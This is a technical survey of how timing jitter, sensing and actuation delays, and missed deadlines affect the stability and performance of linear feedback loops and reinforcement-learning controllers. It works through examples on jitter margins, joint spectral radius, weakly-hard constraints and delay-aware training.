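# Timing Jitter and the Worst-Case Robustness of Learned Controllers

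## Control loops, timing jitter and the fixed-period assumption

A feedback controller steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring it, computing a correction and applying that correction. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all work this way. In a digital controller, a program makes corrections at separate moments, which the engineer designing it normally assumes are evenly spaced. Timing jitter is the irregular deviation of the actual times from the planned ones. *Using JitterTime to Analyze Transient Performance in Adaptive and Reconfigurable Control Systems* (Cervin, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2019) lists the assumptions of standard theory: measurements at a fixed rate, a constant delay between measuring and acting, and no lost measurements or commands. These assumptions may hold when the controller has a processor to itself, but they are much less likely to hold when it shares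 a processor or a network with other work.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, usually depend on the same assumption. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) points out that many of the algorithms assume steps of fixed duration and an environment that stands still until the next action arrives, but a physical robot keeps moving while its computer works.

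A small two-wheeled robot, for example, might read its sensors every 20 milliseconds, pass the readings through a neural network and send the result to its motors. It runs at 50 Hz, and its control period, the intended time between two successive commands, is h = 20 ms. *Using Jitterbug to Derive Control Loop Timing Requirements* (Cervin, 2003) cites a rule of thumb that the product of the period and the loop's bandwidth (roughly, the fastest motion it can follow, in radians per second) should be between 0.2 and 0.6. For a 20 ms period, that gives a bandwidth of 10 to 30 radians per second, or about 1.6 to 4.8 oscillations per second. Delay and jitter may require a shorter period.

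Control loops usually use a zero-order hold, in which the actuator keeps applying the last command until a new one arrives. If a command is late, the previous one therefore acts for longer than planned.

### One timeline

Suppose the design calls for sensor readings at 0, 20, 40 and 60 ms, with each command taking effect 8 ms after the reading it is based on. This 8 ms interval is the delay.

In the first cycle, the robot reads its sensors at 0 ms and issues a command at 8 ms, as planned. The second reading is due at 20 ms, but another program is using the processor, so the robot reads its sensors at 23 ms. It issues the second command at 31 ms, after the normal 8 ms delay. The third reading happens on time at 40 ms. The gaps between readings are therefore 23 ms and 17 ms, and this variation in the time between successive readings is called sampling jitter.

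In the third cycle something interrupts the computation, and the command takes effect at 54 ms instead of 48 ms. This 6 ms shift is execution jitter, the variation in when a computed command takes effect relative to the intended time. The second command, which was 3 ms late, also had some. If the delay were 14 ms in every cycle, as it is in this one, the robot would react more slowly but without execution jitter, and the designer could plan for the delay.

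In the fourth cycle, the robot reads its sensors at 60 ms, and the computation is still running at 80 ms, when the next cycle is due. This is a deadline miss if the design allots one period to each computation. If the operating system abandons the late computation and the fifth cycle runs normally, the next command comes at 88 ms. The third command, issued at 54 ms, then acts for 34 ms instead of 20 ms.

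Cervin and colleagues simulated three policies an operating system can apply to a late computation: abandon it, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. Their controller shared a processor with two higher-priority programs, and each computation had a 10 per cent chance of taking longer than normal, up to twice as long. Abandoning worked best overall, although several missed deadlines in a row could degrade control. Skipping coped better with severe overload. Queueing did worst, since one missed deadline often led to another.

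The jitter bound, J, is the largest timing shift that an analysis assumes possible. Papers define it differently, which matters when comparing results. Cervin (2012), in *Stability and Worst-Case Performance Analysis of Sampled-Data Control Systems*, uses the full width of the window. A command due at 8 ms that may arrive between 5 and 11 ms has an output jitter of 6 ms, even though it is never more than 3 ms early or late. Schwarzmann and Käser (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter*, use a fraction of the nominal period, so 10 per cent jitter lets the robot's 20 ms interval range from 18 to 22 ms. They recommend keeping the shift below one full period and treating anything longer as a delay.

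### Where the variation comes from

On a shared processor, the operating system decides which program runs when, and it can suspend the control program to run a more urgent one. According to Buttazzo and Cervin's *Comparative Assessment and Evaluation of Jitter Control Methods* (2007), the resulting delay and jitter depend on the scheduling algorithm, the overall workload, the parameters of the individual programs and how they interact. Schwarzmann and Käser studied the subject because carmakers are moving functions onto central vehicle computers, where more programs compete for the same resources.

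*How Does Control Timing Affect Performance?* (Cervin, Henriksson and colleagues, 2003) adds further causes of jitter. Programs block one another while waiting for a shared resource. Some computations take longer on some data than on others. Caches, the small fast memories inside a processor, make the same calculation faster or slower depending on what ran before it. Networks between sensor, computer and motor add transmission delays. A neural-network policy is exposed to all of this through its inference time, the time it needs to turn an observation into a command. General-purpose products such as Linux, Windows and Ethernet, which cost less than specialised ones, are designed for good average performance rather than a good worst case.

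To bound the delay, engineers start from the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. That figure covers the program alone; interruptions come on top. For programs with fixed priorities, Cervin's 2003 paper gives the standard calculation

L = C + Σⱼ ⌈L/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where L is the longest delay, C the worst-case execution time of the control program, and the sum runs over all more urgent programs, each with its own period Tⱼ and worst-case execution time Cⱼ. The brackets round up, and count how often each program can interrupt. Say the robot's policy needs at most 8 ms and the only more urgent program is a camera driver that takes at most 6 ms, once every 50 ms. Then L = 8 + 6 = 14 ms. A miss of the 20 ms deadline would mean that one of the execution times was wrong, or that the list of programs was incomplete.

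Logical execution time removes execution jitter instead of bounding it, by making every command take effect at a fixed moment, however early its computation finished. The simulations of deadline misses described above worked this way, with a separate unit releasing each command at the end of its period. On the robot, the command based on the reading at 0 ms would take effect at 20 ms whether it was ready at 8 ms or at 14 ms. This makes the delay longer, and even a constant delay can reduce performance. In Cervin's servo motor example, performance was quite sensitive to delay although the controller compensated for it optimally. The rule also does not help after a missed deadline, when the actuator continues with the old value.

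### How the period enters the decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a control task as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' from state s under action a, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the robot, a state consists of its position, tilt and speeds, and an action is a motor command. The Markov property requires that the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π maps the controller's observations to commands; here it is the neural network. The return is the total reward a policy collects in one episode, and many algorithms multiply the reward at step k by γᵏ so that later rewards count for less.

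Milliseconds appear nowhere in that list, yet the period is there, inside the transition probabilities. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, make the construction explicit. They begin with a system that evolves continuously, ds/dt = F(s,a). Starting from s, they hold a constant for one time step, and the state at the end of the step is the next state s'. Each length of step defines its own decision process, so it is clearer to write P_h(s'|s,a). For a linear system with state x and command u, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the result is exact:

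x' = e^(Ah) x + (∫₀ʰ e^(Aτ) dτ) B u.

Both terms contain h.

A simple example shows how much timing variation can matter. Let x be the robot's position relative to a target, and let the motor command set its speed u directly, so that after an interval h its position is x' = x + hu. A policy that commands u = −50x, in units per second, removes the error in one step when h is 20 ms. With an interval of 23 ms, the robot overshoots by 15 per cent of the original error, and with the 34 ms hold from the timeline, it overshoots by 70 per cent. At a steady 40 ms, it swings from one side of the target to the other indefinitely, and at longer steady intervals the swings grow.

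Delay also makes the next state depend on an earlier action. With 8 ms of delay, the previous command still acts for the first 8 ms after each reading and the new one acts for the remaining 12 ms, so x' = x + 0.008 u_prev + 0.012 u. The Markov property therefore fails unless the state includes the previous command. If the delay rises to 14 ms, the weights become 0.014 and 0.006.

The discount factor and rewards must also be adjusted for the step length. A discount factor γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is 2 seconds at 50 Hz and 10 seconds at 10 Hz. Tallec and colleagues therefore raise γ to the power of the step length and multiply the reward by that length. Even with these changes, standard deep Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, broke down at small steps in their experiments. An action that lasts only briefly hardly changes the return,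 so the differences between action values that the network has to learn shrink in proportion to the step.

A controller with memory has a period built into it too. If the robot estimates its speed by dividing the change in position by 20 ms, an interval of 23 ms makes the estimate 15 per cent too high. Schwarzmann and Käser calculate the equivalent error for the common proportional-integral-derivative controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. If every interval is 10 per cent too long, the gains on the sum and the rate of change shift by about 10 per cent. They think this underlies the engineers' rule that jitter of up to 10 per cent is acceptable, but the calculation assumes a constant shift, whereas jitter varies from step to step.

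### Average case and worst case

Under jitter each step has its own interval, and P_h gives way to a sequence of different transition models. Write θ for the timing sequence of one episode, meaning all the moments at which readings happen and commands take effect, and R(π,θ) for the return of policy π under that timing, averaged over everything else left to chance, such as sensor noise. Two objectives then suggest themselves:

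average case: R_avg(π) = E over θ drawn from D of R(π,θ)

worst case: R_wc(π) = minimum over θ in T of R(π,θ)

D is a probability distribution over timing sequences. De Asis and Sutton used one in a simulated servo task, with intervals that had a mean of 40, 80 or 120 ms and a standard deviation of 10 ms, plus a 1 per cent chance of an interval around one second to imitate a communication error. T is a set of permitted sequences, without probabilities. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) defines its set as every sequence in which each interval differs from the nominal interval by at most a given fraction. At 15 per cent, the robot's T contains every sequence of intervals between 17 and 23 ms. One can think of the minimum as the result of a timing adversary choosing the most damaging sequence in T.

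Training tends to optimize the first objective. If a simulator draws each interval independently from one distribution, averaging P_h over that distribution gives an ordinary Markov decision process again. The jitter then acts as one more source of noise during learning, and the policy learns to perform well under typical timing.

If D produces only sequences in T, the worst case cannot exceed the average, but it can be far lower, partly because averaging dilutes rare failures. For example, a policy that earns 100 in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and nothing in the other has an average of 99.9 and a worst case of zero. A test of 100 random episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of missing that failure.

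The order of the intervals can also cause harm, even when their sizes alone would not. Schwarzmann and Lunze show a linear controller that is stable when every interval is 15 per cent too long, stable when every interval is 15 per cent too short, and unstable when the two alternate. If a coin toss decided each interval, the chance that a given run of forty alternated strictly would be about one in 550 billion, so random testing would hardly ever produce a long run of this kind. A real scheduler could easily produce one. If a more urgent program runs every 40 ms and delays every second sensor reading by 3 ms, the robot's intervals alternate between 23 and 17 ms for as long as that program runs.

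In Cervin's servo example, again at a 20 ms period, the average-case tool Jitterbug computes an average cost and finds how much jitter the loop can have before that cost exceeds a chosen limit. It assumes that delays are independent from one period to the next, and it certifies stability only in the mean-square sense, so a particular sequence of delays might still destabilise the loop, though the model gives this probability zero. The result also depends on the assumed delay distribution. Cervin used uniform distributions and said they might be too benign, while assuming that delays jump between their extremes might be too pessimistic.

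An analysis that uses only bounds on the timing does not require D, but it may guard against timing that cannot occur. Cervin's 2012 analysis requires only the limits on each shift, and it covers constant, random and deliberately chosen delays. However, it allows the reading and the command to shift independently, although the two are likely to be linked in a real system, and this can make the result more conservative than the hardware requires. Enlarging T can only lower R_wc or leave it unchanged, so a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without the bound J and the other restrictions that define T.

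## What proofs show about jitter in linear control loops

### The effect of one late command

If the plant (the physical system being controlled) is linear, with dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the effect of a single late command has an exact formula.

Suppose a new command u_new is due at the start of a period of length h but arrives t seconds late. Under a zero-order hold, the old command u_old acts for the first t seconds and the new one for the remaining h − t. A command that acts at moment s of the period leaves the plant h − s seconds to carry its effect forward, so it enters the final state with the weight e^(A(h−s))B. Now compare the late case with the punctual one. The plant's own motion is the same in both, and after t seconds the command is the same too. Only the first t seconds differ. Writing r for h − s, the difference in the next state is

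x_late − x_punctual = [∫ e^(Ar)B dr, for r from h − t to h] × (u_old − u_new).

The integral depends on the lateness t. For small t it is roughly t e^(Ah)B, so doubling the lateness about doubles the shift. In a plant that oscillates quickly relative to the period, parts of a longer integral can cancel. The other factor is the change in the command. The shift is zero when a robot stands still and repeats the same command, and large when a controller jumps from full power forward to full power backward. The formula requires a linear plant, but the commands may come from any controller, including a neural network. Setting t = h gives the effect of a missed deadline when the actuator keeps the old command for the whole period.

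Take a plant with one state, dx/dt = x + u. Left alone, x moves away from zero and grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The controller reads x and holds u = −3x until the next reading, so after an interval h

x(h) = e^h x − 3(e^h − 1)x = (3 − 2e^h)x.

With h = 0.5 seconds the factor is −0.30. Starting from 1, the state is −0.30 at the second reading and, if the commands arrive on time, 0.09 at the third. If the second command arrives 0.1 seconds late, the old command of −3 stays in effect for that time instead of the new command of 0.89. The integral is e^0.5 − e^0.4 = 0.157, so the shift is 0.157 × (−3.89) = −0.61. The delay, a fifth of a period, changes the third reading from 0.09 to −0.52, which makes the error about six times as large.

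### Average and worst case in the same loop

Now let the readings jitter while each command takes effect at once. An interval of 0.25 seconds multiplies x by 0.43, and one of 0.75 seconds multiplies it by −1.23. If every interval is short or long with equal chance, independently of the others, the average of x² changes at each update by the factor

(0.43² + 1.23²)/2 ≈ 0.85.

The mean square therefore shrinks by about 15 per cent per update, and after 20 updates it is about 4 per cent of its starting value. It would still shrink if 60 per cent of the intervals were long.

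If every interval is long, x grows by 23 per cent per update and is 67 times as large after 20 updates. Under the random model, the chance of 20 long intervals in a row is about one in a million, so such runs contribute little to the average.

In this loop, each interval multiplies x by a number. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the worst sequence repeats the worst interval. The loop is stable for any constant interval below ln 2 (about 0.69) seconds and for any mixture of 0.25- and 0.5-second intervals. With two or more states, the numbers become matrices, and the order of multiplication matters.

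### Stable intervals in an unstable order

Schwarzmann and Lunze's loop, stable at two constant intervals and unstable when they alternate, has an older counterpart in the literature on networked control, which studies loops that run over shared communication links. Hetel, Fiter and colleagues (2017), in *Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling*, credit it to Zhang (2001). Its plant and controller are

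A = [1 3; 2 1], B = [1; 0.6], u = −[1 6]x,

where semicolons separate the rows. With K = −[1 6], one interval of length h multiplies the state by the matrix

Λ(h) = e^(Ah) + (∫₀ʰ e^(As) ds) BK.

At a constant interval the loop is stable if the spectral radius of Λ(h), the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. For intervals of 0.18 and 0.54 seconds the matrices are

Λ(0.18) ≈ [1.078 −0.757; 0.286 0.358], with spectral radius 0.776,

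Λ(0.54) ≈ [2.031 −4.843; 1.366 −3.011], with spectral radius 0.708.

Both loops are comfortably stable. A short interval followed by a long one multiplies the state by the product

Λ(0.54)Λ(0.18) ≈ [0.807 −3.272; 0.613 −2.113],

whose eigenvalues are −1.005 and −0.301, so the alternating loop is unstable. The same calculation for other repeating patterns gives the following factors.

| Repeating pattern of intervals (seconds) | Spectral radius per repetition |
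|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.776 |
| 0.54 | 0.708 |
| 0.18, 0.54 | 1.005 |
| 0.18, 0.18, 0.54 | 1.123 |
| 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.54 | 0.943 |
| 0.18, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.389 |

If the same matrix keeps acting, a spectral radius below 1 means that the state eventually converges to the origin, but it can grow a lot first. One long interval takes the state from (0, 1) to (−4.84, −3.01), 5.7 times as far from the origin. Further long intervals would eventually bring it back toward the origin, but changing the interval interrupts that return. Two short intervals before each long one happen to interrupt it more effectively than one or three.

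When short and long intervals alternate, the state grows by only 0.5 per cent over each pair and takes about 100 seconds to double, so the growth would be hard to notice in a short test. When the pattern is two short intervals and one long, the state doubles in under six seconds. If a fair coin toss decides each interval, however, the mean square of the state shrinks by about 15 per cent per interval.

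*Tutorial on arbitrary and state-dependent sampling* (Fiter, Omran and colleagues, 2014) gives a second plant that behaves this way. It is stable at a constant sampling interval of either 1.5 or 3 seconds, but alternating the two makes the state grow by about 20 per cent per pair. The same loop is unstable at a constant interval of either 2.1 or 4 seconds, but stable when those two alternate. An engineer therefore cannot determine whether a loop is stable under jitter by testing constant intervals, even if the tests include both ends of the permitted range.

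Sampling fast enough removes the problem. Hetel and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Hsu and Sastry that if the controller would stabilise the plant with continuous feedback, the loop is stable for every sequence of sampling intervals that stay below some bound. Zhang's loop meets the theorem's condition. The theorem establishes that a bound exists, and much of the later research is about calculating a useful one.

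A common method is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(x) = xᵀPx that is positive everywhere except at the target. If V falls across every permitted interval, the loop is stable whatever order the intervals come in. This requires Λ(h)ᵀPΛ(h) − P to be negative definite for every h in the range. Since a range contains infinitely many intervals, engineers often enclose all the matrices Λ(h) in a polytope, a many-sided solid in the space of matrices, and check only its corners. A stable loop can fail this test because the polytope includes matrices that the plant never produces, or because the loop may need a V of a more complicated shape. *Convex conditions for robust stability analysis and stabilization* (2013) avoids some of these false failures with a condition that holds exactly when some controller can make a single quadratic V fall across every interval between a minimum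 and a maximum.

### The jitter margin

Many systems can use a hardware clock to take readings on time, which leaves only execution jitter. In *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004) analyse this case for a linear plant and a linear controller. Let L be the shortest possible delay. The jitter margin Jm(L) is the largest number for which the loop stays stable under every sequence of delays between L and L + Jm(L).

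Their calculation uses a theorem by Kao and Lincoln. For delays between zero and J, with J shorter than one period h, its condition becomes

G(ω) × |e^(iω) − 1| × √(J/h) < 1 for every frequency ω between 0 and π.

Here |e^(iω) − 1| is the relative change from one command to the next when the commands oscillate at frequency ω. G(ω) measures how strongly an error in the applied command returns, through the plant and the controller, as a change in later commands. The condition therefore combines lateness with the change in command, as the formula for one late command does, and adds the amplification of the loop. If the product of the first two factors has a maximum of X, the condition allows any J below h/X², so doubling X cuts the allowed jitter to a quarter.

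In one example the period is 10 ms and the plant behaves like a simple servo motor. With a proportional-integral-derivative controller, the loop tolerates a constant delay of up to 7.8 ms, but the guarantee for varying delays covers only the range from 0 to 3.7 ms. A second controller, designed for a constant delay of 5 ms, tolerates constant delays of up to 15.5 ms. Its largest jitter margin is 7.1 ms, at a minimum delay of 4.8 ms. In both cases the jitter margin is less than half the longest constant delay the loop tolerates.

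The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a loop may tolerate more jitter than these margins indicate, though Cervin and colleagues consider the theorem not very conservative. The theorem does not cover jitter in the readings.

A designer can use the margin to set a deadline. If the delay is at least L, the loop stays stable with any deadline up to L + Jm(L), which is about 12 ms for the second controller. A loop close to that limit would perform badly, so the designer may require extra margin. In the paper's example, the loop must remain stable even with a further constant delay of about 6 ms, which reduces the allowable jitter to 1.4 ms and the deadline to 6.4 ms.

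The margin also shows whether several controllers can share a processor. Cervin and colleagues scheduled three controllers, each needing 0.15 ms of computing time, on one processor. In the first schedule, the slowest controller finished between 0.15 and 0.90 ms after its start signal. Its jitter of 0.75 ms exceeded its margin of 0.47 ms, so stability was not certain, and a simulation showed the loop close to instability. After ten rounds of adjusting the periods, its jitter was 0.30 ms and its margin 1.18 ms, but the fastest controller's period had increased from 0.35 ms to 0.56 ms.

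### The joint spectral radius

Lyapunov functions and jitter margins give sufficient conditions. If only a finite number of things can happen in each step, there is also an exact criterion, the joint spectral radius. Take one matrix for each possible event, form every product of k of these matrices, find the largest by some measure of size, and take its k-th root. The joint spectral radius is the limit as k grows:

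ρ = lim max ‖A_k ⋯ A_2 A_1‖^(1/k).

ρ is the long-run growth factor per step under the worst sequence of intervals. If ρ is below 1, the state decays to zero under every sequence, and if ρ is above 1, at least one sequence makes it grow. In the one-state loop with intervals of 0.25 and 0.75 seconds, ρ is 1.23, the larger of the two factors. In Zhang's loop, the pattern of two short intervals and one long has a growth factor of 1.123 over three steps, so ρ is at least the cube root of that, 1.04.

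Every repeating pattern gives a lower bound in this way. An upper bound is harder to find because it has to hold for all sequences. Numerical tools search for a common Lyapunov function or a related certificate, and they generally return two bounds on ρ rather than its exact value. When 1 lies between the bounds, stability remains undetermined.

The definition assumes that any event can follow any other, which may be too pessimistic for a scheduler that never produces certain sequences. Jitter that can take any value in a range also produces infinitely many matrices, so an engineer must approximate the range by a finite set before using the criterion. Deadline misses fit the method better because each computation either finishes in time or does not.

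### Missed deadlines

Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, use the joint spectral radius for controllers designed without deadline misses in mind. They assume a limit on consecutive misses, so every permitted history can be divided into blocks that each end with a met deadline: a hit alone, one miss then a hit, and so on up to the limit. These blocks can follow one another in any order, as the joint spectral radius requires. They applied the procedure to a synthetic example and an industrial case.

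The one-state loop shows how the limit on consecutive misses can determine stability. Suppose the period is 0.25 seconds, the loop keeps the old command after a miss, and the next computation starts afresh. A hit alone multiplies x by 0.43. One miss followed by a hit takes 0.5 seconds and multiplies x by −0.30, while two misses followed by a hit take 0.75 seconds and multiply x by −1.23. The loop is therefore stable for every allowed order of hits and misses if the limit is one miss in a row. It is unstable if the limit is two, because the sequence of two misses and a hit can repeat forever, increasing the magnitude of x each time.

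A weakly-hard constraint can prevent that repetition by limiting the misses in every window of consecutive computations. If at most two of any four computations may miss, the computation after two misses and a hit must also be a hit. The combined factor is then −1.23 × 0.43 = −0.53, and the loop is stable. If at most two of any three may miss, which also allows two misses in a row, the pattern of two misses and a hit can repeat indefinitely and the loop is unstable.

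Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, restrict the joint spectral radius to the sequences of deadline hits and misses that a constraint permits. They draw a graph in which each node represents a recent history of hits and misses and each arrow an outcome that the constraint permits next. They then combine each matrix of the control loop with the corresponding arrows to form larger matrices. Any forbidden sequence of these larger matrices multiplies to zero, so their ordinary joint spectral radius equals the restricted one.

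Their example is a three-state plant typical of the process industry, with a proportional-integral controller and a period of 0.5 seconds. After a missed deadline, the operating system follows either the abandoning or the skipping policy. The actuator either holds the old command or applies zero until a new one arrives. The table gives their tightest lower and upper bounds on the joint spectral radius.

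| Misses allowed | Abandon, apply zero | Abandon, hold | Skip, apply zero | Skip, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in any 2 | 0.960 to 1.070 | 0.926 to 1.029 | 0.922 to 0.924 | 0.958 |
| 1 in any 3 | 0.920 to 0.995 | 0.894 to 0.971 | 0.898 to 0.974 | 0.917 to 0.988 |
| 2 in any 3 | 0.983 to 1.124 | 0.956 to 1.085 | 0.953 to 1.034 | 0.982 to 1.070 |

With at most one miss in any three computations, all four combinations are stable. With at most one miss in any two, the analysis proves stability only for the skipping policy. The abandoning policy may also be stable, since its bounds lie on both sides of 1. The same is true of every combination in the last row.

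Vreman and colleagues also prove that tightening a constraint never raises the joint spectral radius, because it only removes sequences from the set. The proof for one miss in any three therefore covers one in any ten or one in any hundred. The theorem can also improve upper bounds. Under the skipping policy with zero commands, the upper bound for one miss in any three is 0.974, but the looser constraint of one in any two has an upper bound of 0.924, so the true value for one in three is also at most 0.924.

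Computing power limits the method because the larger matrices grow with the number of histories the graph must track. With two misses in any six under the skipping policy, the more accurate of the two methods for finding upper bounds ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB.

Misses may also come in bursts. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, cite a survey in which practitioners reported blackouts of more than ten consecutive periods. They therefore study a model in which up to m consecutive misses are followed by a guaranteed run of hits. Their main example is a Furuta pendulum, an upright pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm, with a control period of 10 ms. With the motor off, the falling motion in their linear model grows by about 6 per cent per period, or about 76 per cent over ten periods.

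They compare two assumptions about the bursts. If the same burst and recovery repeat forever, stability depends on a single matrix product. If the burst length can change from one occurrence to the next, stability depends on the joint spectral radius. Many more cases pass the stability test when the pattern is fixed. When the operating system abandons late computations and the actuator holds the old command, the tolerable burst length peaks at recoveries of 1, 5, 9, 13 and 19 hits. These peaks come from the natural rhythm of the loop, and the extra tolerance disappears once the burst or recovery length varies. An engineer who tested the pendulum with one regular pattern of misses could easily hit one of these peaks and overestimate the burst length the loop can tolerate.

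### Performance and safety during misses

A stable loop eventually settles, but it may overshoot too far first. The one-state loop with at most two misses in any four computations is stable, as shown above. If it starts at x = 1 and misses the next two deadlines, the first command, −3, acts for 0.75 seconds and drives the state to −1.23. If x is an object's position in metres relative to a target, the object would hit a wall one metre beyond the target.

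Vreman, Cervin and Maggio measure performance by an expected cost that penalises both the error and the motor's effort. They calculate how far this cost rises above its normal level after a burst of missed deadlines, and how many deadlines the controller must then meet before the cost returns close to normal. Unlike the stability test, this calculation includes random disturbances to the plant. In tests on 133 models of industrial plants, performance depended significantly more on whether the controller held the old command or applied zero than on whether it abandoned a late computation or let it finish. Experiments on a real pendulum followed the main trends of the simulations, although the linear model describes the pendulum well only near the upright position.

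An expected cost still averages over the disturbances. To rule out hitting the wall, an engineer needs the largest possible deviation from the path the loop would follow if it met every deadline. Over 100 periods there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of hits and misses, about 10³⁰, far too many to simulate one by one. Safety analysis instead calculates, after each period, a region such as a box that contains every state the loop could have reached. If the constraint on misses depends on recent history, it keeps separate regions for different histories. The greatest distance between these regions and the path with no misses is an upper bound on the deviation. If this bound is smaller than the distance from that path to the wall, no permitted sequence causes a collision during the time analysed.

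The boxes must contain all reachable states, so they usually contain some unreachable ones too. This excess can accumulate and make the bound grow without limit, even when the actual deviation stays small. Following exact sequences for several periods before drawing the next box gives a tighter bound but takes longer to compute.

*Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues, 2019) replaces the full description of a weakly-hard loop with a simpler, one-dimensional description that still gives a valid bound. A controller can use it to bound its worst-case state while running, so a system could, for instance, give the control program more processor time when the bound gets too high. Reducing many dimensions to one can lose detail, so the bound may be looser than one from a full calculation.

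### Designing the controller for the misses

In most of these analyses, the engineer designs the controller first and then checks how many missed deadlines it tolerates. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) instead includes the weakly-hard constraint in the design. The method handles several policies for late computations and guarantees both stability and a level of performance under the constraint. In tests on a Furuta pendulum, the resulting controllers significantly outperformed traditional designs. A test on one device doesn't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, and the guarantees hold only as long as the scheduler satisfies the constraint.

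In the one-state loop, such a design might replace u = −3x with the gentler u = −2x, which changes the factor for an interval h to 2 − e^h. With a period of 0.25 seconds, the factor is 0.72 after a hit alone, 0.35 after one miss and a hit, −0.12 after two misses and a hit, and −0.72 after three misses and a hit. All are below 1 in magnitude, so the loop stays stable through runs of up to three misses, in any order and however often they occur. In the example with the wall, two early misses take the state only to −0.12. But when every deadline is met, the error shrinks to 72 per cent per period instead of 43 per cent. Whether the slower convergence is worth accepting depends on how often misses occur and how much harm they do.

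All these calculations require the matrices A and B, or an equivalent model of the plant. *Improved stability conditions for systems under aperiodic sampling* (2021) gives stability conditions for when the engineer knows the model exactly and for when only measured data are available. Both sets of conditions assume only an upper bound on the intervals between readings. *Data-driven analysis and controller design for discrete-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (2021) explains how a proof can work without the exact model. The measurements leave a set of possible matrices that includes those of the real plant. If the loop is stable for every member of the set and every permitted sequence of intervals, it is stable for the real plant too. The same approach can search for a suitable controller. Poorer data leave a larger set, so the proof must cover plants that may be quite unlike the real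 one.

The data-driven proofs still assume a linear plant and a linear controller. A neural-network policy replaces the fixed gain K with a nonlinear function, so each interval no longer has a single matrix Λ(h) that can be multiplied with the others.

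## Simulation tests of policies trained at a fixed period

Researchers usually test how a neural-network policy reacts to altered timing by running it in a simulator. In the most direct experiment, a zero-shot test, they train the policy at one period, change the timing, and measure the return without further training. This shows how much performance the policy loses. To find out why, they need to compare runs that differ in only one suspected cause.

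### Four possible causes

A policy may jump between extreme commands. If the reward does not penalise effort or abrupt changes, the best command is often the largest one the actuator allows. By the late-command formula for linear plants, the harm from lateness grows with the change in the command. For example, if a motor command sets a robot's speed directly and the policy switches from 1 m/s forward to 1 m/s backward, a 10 ms delay leaves the robot 20 mm out of position. If the speed changes by only 0.1 m/s, the same delay leaves it 1 mm out of position. If this explanation is right, then among policies with equal returns, those whose commands change most from step to step should lose the most performance when commands are late.

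Another possible cause is that the reward contains no stability margin. Training measures the return only at the nominal timing, so it does not favour policies that also cope with other timings. In the first section's example, where the command u sets the robot's speed, the policy u = −50x removes the error in one 20 ms step, while u = −25x only halves it. A reward that penalises distance from the target therefore favours −50x. If every command takes effect one full period late and the robot starts at 1 with its motor off, its position under −50x is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and this cycle repeats forever. Under −25x, the position is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and decays to zero. If missing margins are the cause, the nominal return should be a poor predictor of tolerance to jitter, and the policy should also be sensitive to changes unrelated to timing, such as a stronger motor.

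A policy may also measure time in steps when it should use seconds. An estimate of speed from two successive positions has this flaw, and so may a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Tallec and colleagues point out that such a memory must cover a fixed length of physical time even when the steps become very short. This flaw should cause harm at any unfamiliar period, including a steady one. Giving the policy the elapsed time as an input should remove much of the harm, and a policy without memory that receives measured speeds should not have the problem.

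The last candidate is that the policy's inputs don't include its pending command, the one it has issued but that has not yet taken effect. In the example above, if the −50x policy had that command as an input and used it to predict where the robot would be, the robot would reach the target in two steps and stay there. If this is the cause, adding recent commands to the policy's inputs should restore most of the lost performance.

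Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) varied that input in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. None of the experiments below isolates any of the other three causes, so on this evidence those causes remain conjectures.

### Training under a delay of whole steps

Wang and colleagues used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), in which simulated bodies learn to run, hop or walk. They delayed the observations by a whole number of steps. They also proved that, for whole-step delays, the effect on the policy depends only on the total delay, not on how it is divided among sensing, computing and acting. In the standard versions of these tasks, a step lasts 50 ms for Ant and HalfCheetah but 8 ms for Hopper and Walker2d, so a one-step delay is about six times as long in the first two.

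Their policies trained under the delay they later faced, so this was not a zero-shot test. The baseline was soft actor-critic, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows from a state and a command. Because only the actor runs after training, the critic can learn from stored data in which every delayed observation has been matched to its true time. The table gives average scores over the four tasks after two million training steps, as a percentage of the baseline's score without delay. Each score comes from eight training runs.

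| Fixed delay in steps | Standard soft actor-critic | Critic sees undelayed states | Policy also sees past commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 84.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| 8 | −1.0 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
| 12 | −0.7 | 32.3 | 64.7 |

In the first two columns of scores, the policy has the same inputs and only the critic's information differs. At a delay of one step, this difference raises the score from 40.3 to 92.9. A policy that sees only delayed observations can evidently do well in these tasks, so most of the loss at short delays came from the standard algorithm's failure to learn such a policy. At delays of eight and twelve steps, the policy's own inputs matter much more, and including past commands among them roughly doubles the score.

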